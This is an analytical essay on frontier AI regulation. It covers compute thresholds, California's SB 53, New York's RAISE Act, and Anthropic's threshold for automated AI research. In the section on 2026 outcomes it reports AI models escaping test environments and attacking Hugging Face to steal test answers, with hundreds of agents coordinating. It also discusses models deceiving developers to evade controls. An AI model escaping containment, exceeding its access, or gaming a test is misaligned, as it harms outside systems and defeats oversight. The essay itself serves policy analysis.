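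Of these points, the incentive to train just below the threshold seems the least serious under existing laws. A company that cuts a tenth from a $100 million training run saves $10 million, probably more than it would save by avoiding some safety reports, so it already has good reason to economise. The incentive to stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations would be much stronger if crossing the line meant a ban. Ball was right about efficiency, as Kaplan's statement shows, but his assumption that the largest companies take safety seriously enough for a law covering only them to add little now looks less convincing. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

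Defenders of compute thresholds agree that compute is a crude measure of danger, and want to limit its role. Pistillo and colleagues, including the compute researcher Lennart Heim, would use it as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Transformer, an AI news publication, described a process in which every model above the threshold would undergo tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and only the results of those tests could lead to restrictions. Without the filter, a government would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that could not be dangerous, and start-ups would suffer most. Transformer considers the alternatives to compute worse. The number of users, for instance, is a poor indicator of a model's capabilities and is known only after release.

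This answers the complaint that compute is a poor measure of risk, because a filter's two kinds of error are not equally serious. If it selects a harmless model, the developer pays for some tests, but a dangerous model that it misses may get no official examination. A filter should therefore be set low, and most of the American ones are set at 10²⁶. Transformer based its argument on the observation that the best language models had consistently been those with the most compute. That ranking may still hold, since Kaplan's figures don't show that models with less compute are usually better, only that the ranking now starts at a lower level of compute than legislators assumed.

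The drawback of a lower threshold is that it covers smaller companies. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, then 10²⁵ cost about $10 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Sacks made this complaint in October about a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted with a threshold of 10²⁵. In a post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that the bill would eventually apply to most of Silicon Valley. The prediction becomes more plausible as computing gets cheaper, but its importance depends on what the companies would have to do. A few days of standard tests would be a modest burden at that scale, but a permanent team of outside inspectors could be crippling.

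### Thresholds that move

Pistillo and colleagues say that any compute threshold needs a way to be updated, and several of these measures had one. The Biden order left revision of the technical conditions to the Commerce Department. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, fixed its figures, including the 10²⁶ threshold, only until 2027, after which California's Government Operations Agency could have set new ones each year.

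SB 53 gives no agency the power to update its definitions. An earlier draft let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed this to satisfy opponents, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025). They also raised the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. The California Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and can recommend new ones, but cannot adopt them. The legislature acknowledged in the law itself that smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

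California is now considering further legislation. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans, a move that CalMatters described as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 7 December Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53 and lower its threshold to 10²⁵ (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026). Newsom had signed SB 53 a little over 14 months earlier. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about 15 months of gains, so AB 1 would do little more than restore the reach SB 53 had when it became law, and that reach would immediately start to shrink again.

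The law could account for the decline by dividing the threshold by six every year. Starting from 10²⁶, it would reach about 4.6 × 10²³ after three years, not far above the level at which the EU begins to treat a model as general-purpose. It would then cover many ordinary products. Whether that is excessive depends on what the law is for. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 will be just as able to in 2029, however little it costs to train by then, unless defences have improved. If the purpose is to catch new dangers when they first appear, the threshold should instead follow the frontier, which may mean raising it. Transformer favoured this approach for detecting risks early, but left open whether the threshold should rise or fall in the long run.

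Some versions of SB 1047 covered models above a compute threshold and also models with *similar* capabilities. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge". It would catch the highly efficient Claude models, but only after someone had tested them, so the developer would lose the advance notice that made compute attractive. Another possibility is to regulate by company. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a second California bill whose strictest limits would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained at least one model above 10²⁵ FLOP. A company of that size could not escape the limits by making its next model more efficient, but a small company with one very efficient and very dangerous model could fall outside them. Such a company becomes more likely as training methods improve.

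## Transparency laws as the alternative: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require frontier developers to disclose information, and neither bans specific model capabilities. They therefore resemble the transparency measures that almost all of Field's interviewees favoured.

### Disclosure as a source of evidence

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three scholars, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, how California should approach AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), starts from the choice between acting too early and acting too late, which the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". The California Report proposes starting with rules that produce evidence. Companies would publish how they test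 their models and handle the risks, independent researchers would check those claims, and a public body would collect reports of accidents. Lawmakers could then base stricter rules on what they learned.

The report bases its case for mandatory disclosure partly on the history of the oil industry. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues find AI companies secretive, though they do not accuse them of the same motives. In a 2024 transparency index, major developers scored an average of 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models after release.

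Climate change unfolded over decades, though, so late evidence was still useful. The report acknowledges that AI allows much less time. Its slogan is "trust but verify", and it also says transparency is "often insufficient" without independent verification.

The report says that thresholds rely on imperfect proxies, and describes useful ones as "pragmatic compromises" between what matters and what someone can measure. It suggests asking when a quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether an outsider can check it. Without outside checks, companies may decide for themselves that a law does not apply to them, which the report says happened under an earlier AI law in New York. It advises lawmakers to provide for changing the metric itself as well as the number.

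### The shared definition of catastrophic risk

Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
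- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Information that is already publicly available in similar form does not count, and neither does a fall in a company's share price.

The figures determine what a company's safety plans and risk assessments have to cover, and which dangers an employee may report with legal protection. Exceeding them does not itself trigger a ban, as crossing a red line would. If a company concluded that its new model posed a catastrophic risk, it would have to publish a summary of that assessment when it released the model, but neither law would forbid the release unless the company's own safety plan did.

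Automated AI research fits the definition poorly, because it counts only if the system might escape control or lead to one of the other listed harms. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that California still needs a response to AI that fully automates its own development. Some of them worked on the California Report, so they are sympathetic critics.

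### SB 53, duty by duty

SB 53's central duty applies to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses models against them and responds to the risks it finds. It must also address risks from models the company uses only internally.

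SB 53 comes closest to a red line in requiring companies to follow their own safety frameworks. If a company's framework says it will not release a model with a certain capability, releasing one breaks state law. But the company chooses the threshold and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that expects to miss a commitment can therefore rewrite it first. The requirement also gives lawyers a reason to recommend vague commitments, since these are harder to break.

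Under SB 53, any frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Smaller companies need only give basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law sets no minimum. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. These summaries are confidential. An earlier draft of the bill would have made the internal assessments public, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature.

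Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (its learned parameters), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
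- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also forbids companies to silence or punish employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, but it protects only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on an ordinary product team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. If a protected employee shows that the warning contributed to a punishment, the company must prove that it would have taken the same action anyway. Legislators removed contractors from the protections late in the process, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports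 that the late amendments weakened safeguards critics had sought. Unlike the rest of SB 53, the whistleblower provisions cover dangers from any general-purpose model at a frontier developer, including efficient models below the compute threshold.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in the draft. A company just above the revenue threshold takes in $1 million in about 18 hours, so the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a valuable product. The penalties also apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so.

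### How New York's law differs

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended Act copies most of SB 53, often word for word. The amendment also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

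| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff who handle safety risks | None |
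| Agency can add reporting duties | No | Yes |
| First public summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

The new office's power to make rules is probably the most important difference. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. If the list of reportable incidents proves too narrow, New York may be able to extend its reporting rules without new legislation, which California would need.

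Large developers must also file a statement with the office every two years, naming their main owners, and pay a share of the office's costs. A developer that operates a frontier model in New York without a current statement can be fined $1,000 a day. The requirement is a little like a licence, but the Act does not let the office refuse a statement because a model is dangerous.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

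Dean Ball's early criticism of compute thresholds proved right about efficiency. In 2025, he and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* argues that a law should cover large AI companies as a whole, and its sample text would apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced general-purpose AI.

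One reason is that many dangers do not come from a single model. A foreign government might steal a training method, or a disloyal employee might sabotage a company's monitoring software. Hundreds of small models working together could be more dangerous than one large model, even if each falls below a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, where a management failure can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, regulators can approve medicines one by one because a medicine usually does not become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

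They also make an argument that applies to capability thresholds generally. If a law applies only once a company finds that its model is dangerous, the company has a reason not to look, whereas a law based on spending covers the company whatever it finds. A company covered this way could also report at regular intervals and before major decisions, so nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

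The obvious objection is that a company's size is a poor guide to the risk posed by any particular model. Like the spending trigger in California's SB 27, this one would cover a large company's harmless translation model but could miss a small company's dangerous one. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a hugely influential model, and advise against general measures of size such as headcount. They also worry about covering big companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending would avoid covering those companies but could still miss small developers with important models. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous capabilities might spread to many smaller developers, and say they have no very good answer for how to regulate them.

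How much this matters depends on what the law requires. Including a harmless model in a large company's report on its safety practices adds little work, but a regulator enforcing a ban cannot tell from the company's size which model to stop. Spending is therefore a reasonable way to choose who must disclose information or admit inspectors. A red line still requires measuring the model or what the company is doing with it.

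SB 53 is already partly entity-based. Its heaviest duties depend on revenue, and it counts affiliated companies together, which makes it harder for a business to escape those duties by splitting up. But the framework it requires has to cover only models above the compute threshold. A trigger based purely on spending would also cover the efficient Claude models that SB 53 probably misses.

### What the laws produced in 2026

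The first public dispute about compliance came within weeks. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misbehaviour for models with high cybersecurity risk. The group said that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level and that OpenAI had released it without those safeguards. OpenAI disputed this. The case shows how the law can help outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did. It also fits a warning in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

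A much more serious case followed in July, when models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated environment. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. KQED reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 AI agents found a message board that they used to coordinate, and 700 joined in. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

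None of this triggered SB 53's reporting requirement. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the OpenAI attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to the legal institute LawAI, the attack did not qualify as three of the four kinds of incident because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. It might have met some of the conditions for the fourth, deception of the developer, but it was much less clear that it met them all. The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

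The California Report had recommended defining reportable incidents narrowly at first, so that minor reports would not obscure serious ones, and then widening the definition with experience. It also suggested letting agencies widen it. The legislature adopted a narrow definition but gave no agency that power, so closing a gap that was apparent in August still requires a new law.

California's Attorney General does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53. The number of incidents companies have reported is not public, because individual reports are exempt from public-records requests and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Large developers have published frameworks, but according to SB 53's findings, the major companies were already doing so voluntarily. The RAISE Act has produced no results because it is not yet in force.

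The July attack has nevertheless pushed California towards stricter rules. In August OpenAI, which had once fought the law, asked the state to strengthen it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Senator Wiener called the choice of SB 53 over the broader SB 1047 a mistake. In November the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards, and Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would add standards, review and enforcement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already moved in June from supporting transparency to calling for binding rules. Evidence led to proposals for stronger rules, as the California Report hoped, but the most important evidence came from voluntary disclosures.

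### Disclosure and resilience without a fixed limit

The main advantage of these laws is that they could pass without agreement on where danger begins. Companies can update their frameworks as they learn about new risks, whereas a statutory threshold may stay the same for years. Outsiders can also criticise published assessments, as METR did with Anthropic's February risk report.

The same flexibility leaves companies with a great deal of control. They decide which tests to run and how much detail to give, and they may redact trade secrets and security information. Their statements must not be materially misleading, but a company can meet that rule with truthful statements about weak tests. Stronger verification would help with this problem, but it would not stop a company from honestly reporting a dangerous model and then releasing it. Pressure from customers and investors or the threat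 of lawsuits might deter the company, but these take time to have an effect. If an incident occurs in New York in January 2027, the state's office should receive a report within 72 hours, but the public summary may not appear until January 2028.

Another approach is to make society harder to damage. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and put it ahead of limits on capability. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. But they argue that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capability. They therefore want governments to reform institutions and prepare them for powerful AI. This could mean repairing software faster, or checking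 orders for synthetic DNA so that an AI-assisted amateur cannot buy a dangerous sequence.

Unlike the thresholds discussed so far, resilience also protects against models that no law covers. A hospital with well-defended computers is safer from an attack whether it uses a model from OpenAI or one from a small foreign developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan think heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure would be justified if dangerous capabilities spread widely.

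Its weakness is that defenders may adapt more slowly than attackers. Slow adoption may delay many of AI's effects on the economy, but an attacker can use a new capability as soon as it exists. A hospital may take years to replace its old systems. If automated research shortens the time between dangerous capabilities, defenders will have even less time to prepare. Better security and screening also do little about an AI system that is already inside a laboratory, helping to design its successor. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a good case for investing in defences whatever lawmakers decide about red lines, but their case for relying on those defences is much weaker if AI research accelerates sharply.

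## Company thresholds for automated AI research and what happened when one was met

The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires large developers to follow grew out of voluntary commitments. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later. Each company promised to name the thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below them. These thresholds were red lines in principle, but each company set its own, and the commitments carried no penalty for crossing them.

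Twelve companies went on to publish frameworks. METR counted nine that contained capability thresholds and eight that gave conditions for halting development (cited in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the paper that cites this count, argues that the thresholds differ too much to compare and often depend on private tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has crossed one. A company with a weak threshold can claim to meet the same commitments as a stricter rival, which puts pressure on the rival to loosen its own.

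### The thresholds of three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have thresholds for AI that does AI research.

| Framework | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason | Security projects, logging of AI development, alignment tests, externally reviewed risk reports |
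| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
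| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, or could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Stronger security and a safety review, including for large internal deployments |

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind versions are the ones Anterola and colleagues used in their July 2026 comparison. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the company's wording may have changed since.

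A company could pass some of these thresholds years before others. Giving every researcher a good assistant might barely change the overall pace if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. But OpenAI's "Critical" level requires a fivefold acceleration, so progress could quadruple in speed without reaching it. Google DeepMind's threshold uses the word "substantially" without giving a number. Anterola and colleagues think a single measure of the rate of progress could cover all three companies, and they propose a common threshold based on it.

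Only OpenAI's "Critical" level in the table clearly stops development. Anthropic's policy used to contain a comparable rule.

### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. According to the changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company reduced this threshold to a "checkpoint" in October 2024. Reaching the checkpoint would prompt more tests but would no longer require stronger safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that the abilities it originally had in mind did not warrant them.

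The same revision introduced a threshold for AI research. Anthropic reasoned that such a capability could bring advances faster than the company could evaluate them, and that it might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields. According to the text reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a model would reach the threshold if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher or cause "dramatic acceleration" in effective training compute, which is the computing used in training multiplied by the gains from better methods. Acceleration counted as dramatic if effective compute grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated the average growth at 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35², or 1,225-fold, which it rounded to 1,000-fold.

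Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance, and would instead argue for each model that it was far enough from the threshold. Its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and a fixed test could miss a new danger or raise the alarm too early. These are fair objections, but the change also made it harder for outsiders to tell when a model had crossed Anthropic's threshold.

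In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two. Automating an entry-level researcher became "AI R&D-4", and dramatic acceleration became "AI R&D-5". At the lower level, the company had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Only the higher level required security beyond ASL-3, the set of safeguards Anthropic had designed against misuse and against thieves without state backing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a threshold once it had put the required safeguards in place. If it couldn't do so immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

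By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to the lower threshold. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than the company would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5.

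Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The threshold no longer refers to an entry-level researcher. It is now met when a model can replace the company's entire research staff, or when progress doubles, if that happens first. Anthropic also dropped its promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It reasoned that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

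The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the automated-research threshold, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal the model, that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse it, and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's own commitment at this threshold is to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects. In the policy, Anthropic describes the roadmap's contents as "not hard commitments" but goals on which it will publicly grade itself.

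In a later revision, made in April, Anthropic clarified that its threshold of doubled progress referred to the growth of AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, estimates how far apart the two are. Progress comes partly from training with more computing power and partly from better methods. If each used to contribute one unit a year and computing power still does, better methods must contribute three units to double the total to four. But finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' work. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's estimate at this stage is four to nine times as much, rising to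 about ten because each further discovery is harder to make. Anthropic staff had informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. A threshold of doubled productivity would therefore have been met much earlier than one of doubled progress.

The July revision dealt with a less obvious case. Suppose a company's models have been improving by 10 points a year. Growth in computing power then slows, which would cut the improvement to 5 points, but help from AI keeps it at 10. AI has doubled the rate of progress from what it would otherwise have been, yet progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, since the trend might simply continue at the same pace. Progress must now be twice the rate expected without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic admitted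 in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### What the companies and METR found in autumn 2026

In October Google DeepMind reported that its own progress had not accelerated significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

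Anthropic had cautiously reported evidence that pointed the other way. Kwa noted in July that the system card for Anthropic's Mythos model put the overall speed-up "well short of" twofold. In mid-August the company published a 186-page risk report stating that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The report still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before, because Anthropic's best task-based tests had stopped distinguishing between strong models, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

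METR had found the evidence in February's risk report inadequate, but this time it had much deeper access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

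METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

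All these estimates except the point estimate of 1.4 are ranges that include the threshold of 2, so the published data cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic's test also requires the doubling to be due to automation, but only *substantially*. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7. That would be enough to meet the requirement about automation. METR thought other factors had probably helped to start the acceleration in late 2025.

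Readers cannot check most of this reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and say which ones depended on redacted evidence. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since rivals would want to know how a company doubled its pace. But the evidence becomes more sensitive as a company approaches this threshold, so the public will probably see less of it just when it needs it most.

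On the same day, METR criticised the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. Anthropic publicly put the speed-up below a factor of 2, but its private central estimate was only just below 2. It added privately that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", though it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Describing 1.97 as "less than 2" is accurate, but it conceals how close the company was to 2. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived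 from Lagging Indicators*, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

Cotra argued on 6 November that METR's findings meant Anthropic had now crossed it. Four days later the company agreed, for a different reason.

Anthropic made the declaration in its S-1, the document a company files with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Zinner traces the wording through three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently" meet its threshold. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what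 it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

The two statements are compatible, because the policy counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects. Anthropic had included expectations since 2024. This makes sense because benchmark scores reflect the pace of research some months ago, when it produced the models now under test, so a company that waits for them will act late. But outsiders are even less able to check a forecast than a measurement. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic redacted, and Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the models, the size of the expected acceleration or its date.

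Google DeepMind's position also became less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That may not contradict the October finding, since AI can contribute a great deal while the overall rate stays the same, as in the case Anthropic excluded in July. The position may also have changed in the weeks between. Either way, what he calls self-improvement may fall well short of what the company's framework would count.

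### What changed after Anthropic met its threshold

The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. The company said in the filing that it was "evaluating the implications" and that more reports would follow. On 12 November Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic updated the policy page on 2 December, and the July version was still in force (Anthropic, 2026).

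Anthropic had begun much of the work its policy lists for this threshold before meeting it. By April it had launched its "moonshot" security projects, which look for unconventional ways to stop the best-equipped attackers. It also aimed to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it achieved this for its biological-weapons safeguards on 6 October. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Preparing early is sensible, and arguably what a warning threshold is for, but it means meeting the threshold added little.

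The clearest new duty is to get outside review of some risk reports. If a report covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed the threshold, and the public version omits too much for readers to assess its conclusions, at least one independent reviewer must see the full text and publish an opinion. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission, must approve the reviewer. It is uncertain whether this duty now applies, because it requires a *model* to have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has declared only that the company has crossed it, based on future models. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027.

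The policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has, or will imminently have, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' precautions when it has strong evidence that all those with such models are handling them safely. Neither promise applies in a close race where some companies are careful and others are not. There are signs of such a race. On 24 November METR drew attention to newly published OpenAI data on how well OpenAI's models predict text during the first stage of training. The measure had been improving about seven times as fast since early 2026 as in 2022–2025.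 METR does not treat this as a sevenfold gain in overall capability, but the faster improvement makes it harder for Anthropic to claim a clear lead.

Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause for other reasons. Its 14-day waiting period for new models is a separate measure that is not in the policy. The company's interests favour continuing, however. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reads the original filing as a plan to "close the loop" of AI improving AI, with a warning to investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes from the filing that the company will accept evaluators inside its offices but will not slow down alone. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en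 del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

### Whether the revisions show learning or retreat

One explanation for this history is that a company changes its own threshold when keeping it would soon hurt the business, in which case only a law can keep the threshold fixed. Another is that Anthropic was learning how to describe a danger that nobody had described precisely before, and a law that fixed the 2024 wording would have preserved the mistakes in it.

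Anthropic's safety framework scored highest in a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs that process. Anthropic scored 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most kept discretion over decisions such as whether to pause, using phrases like "may consider".

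The grades measure what companies have written down, not whether the commitments are good or whether the companies keep them. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They note that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless the company logs and explains its changes. Anthropic does both, so outsiders can judge its revisions one at a time.

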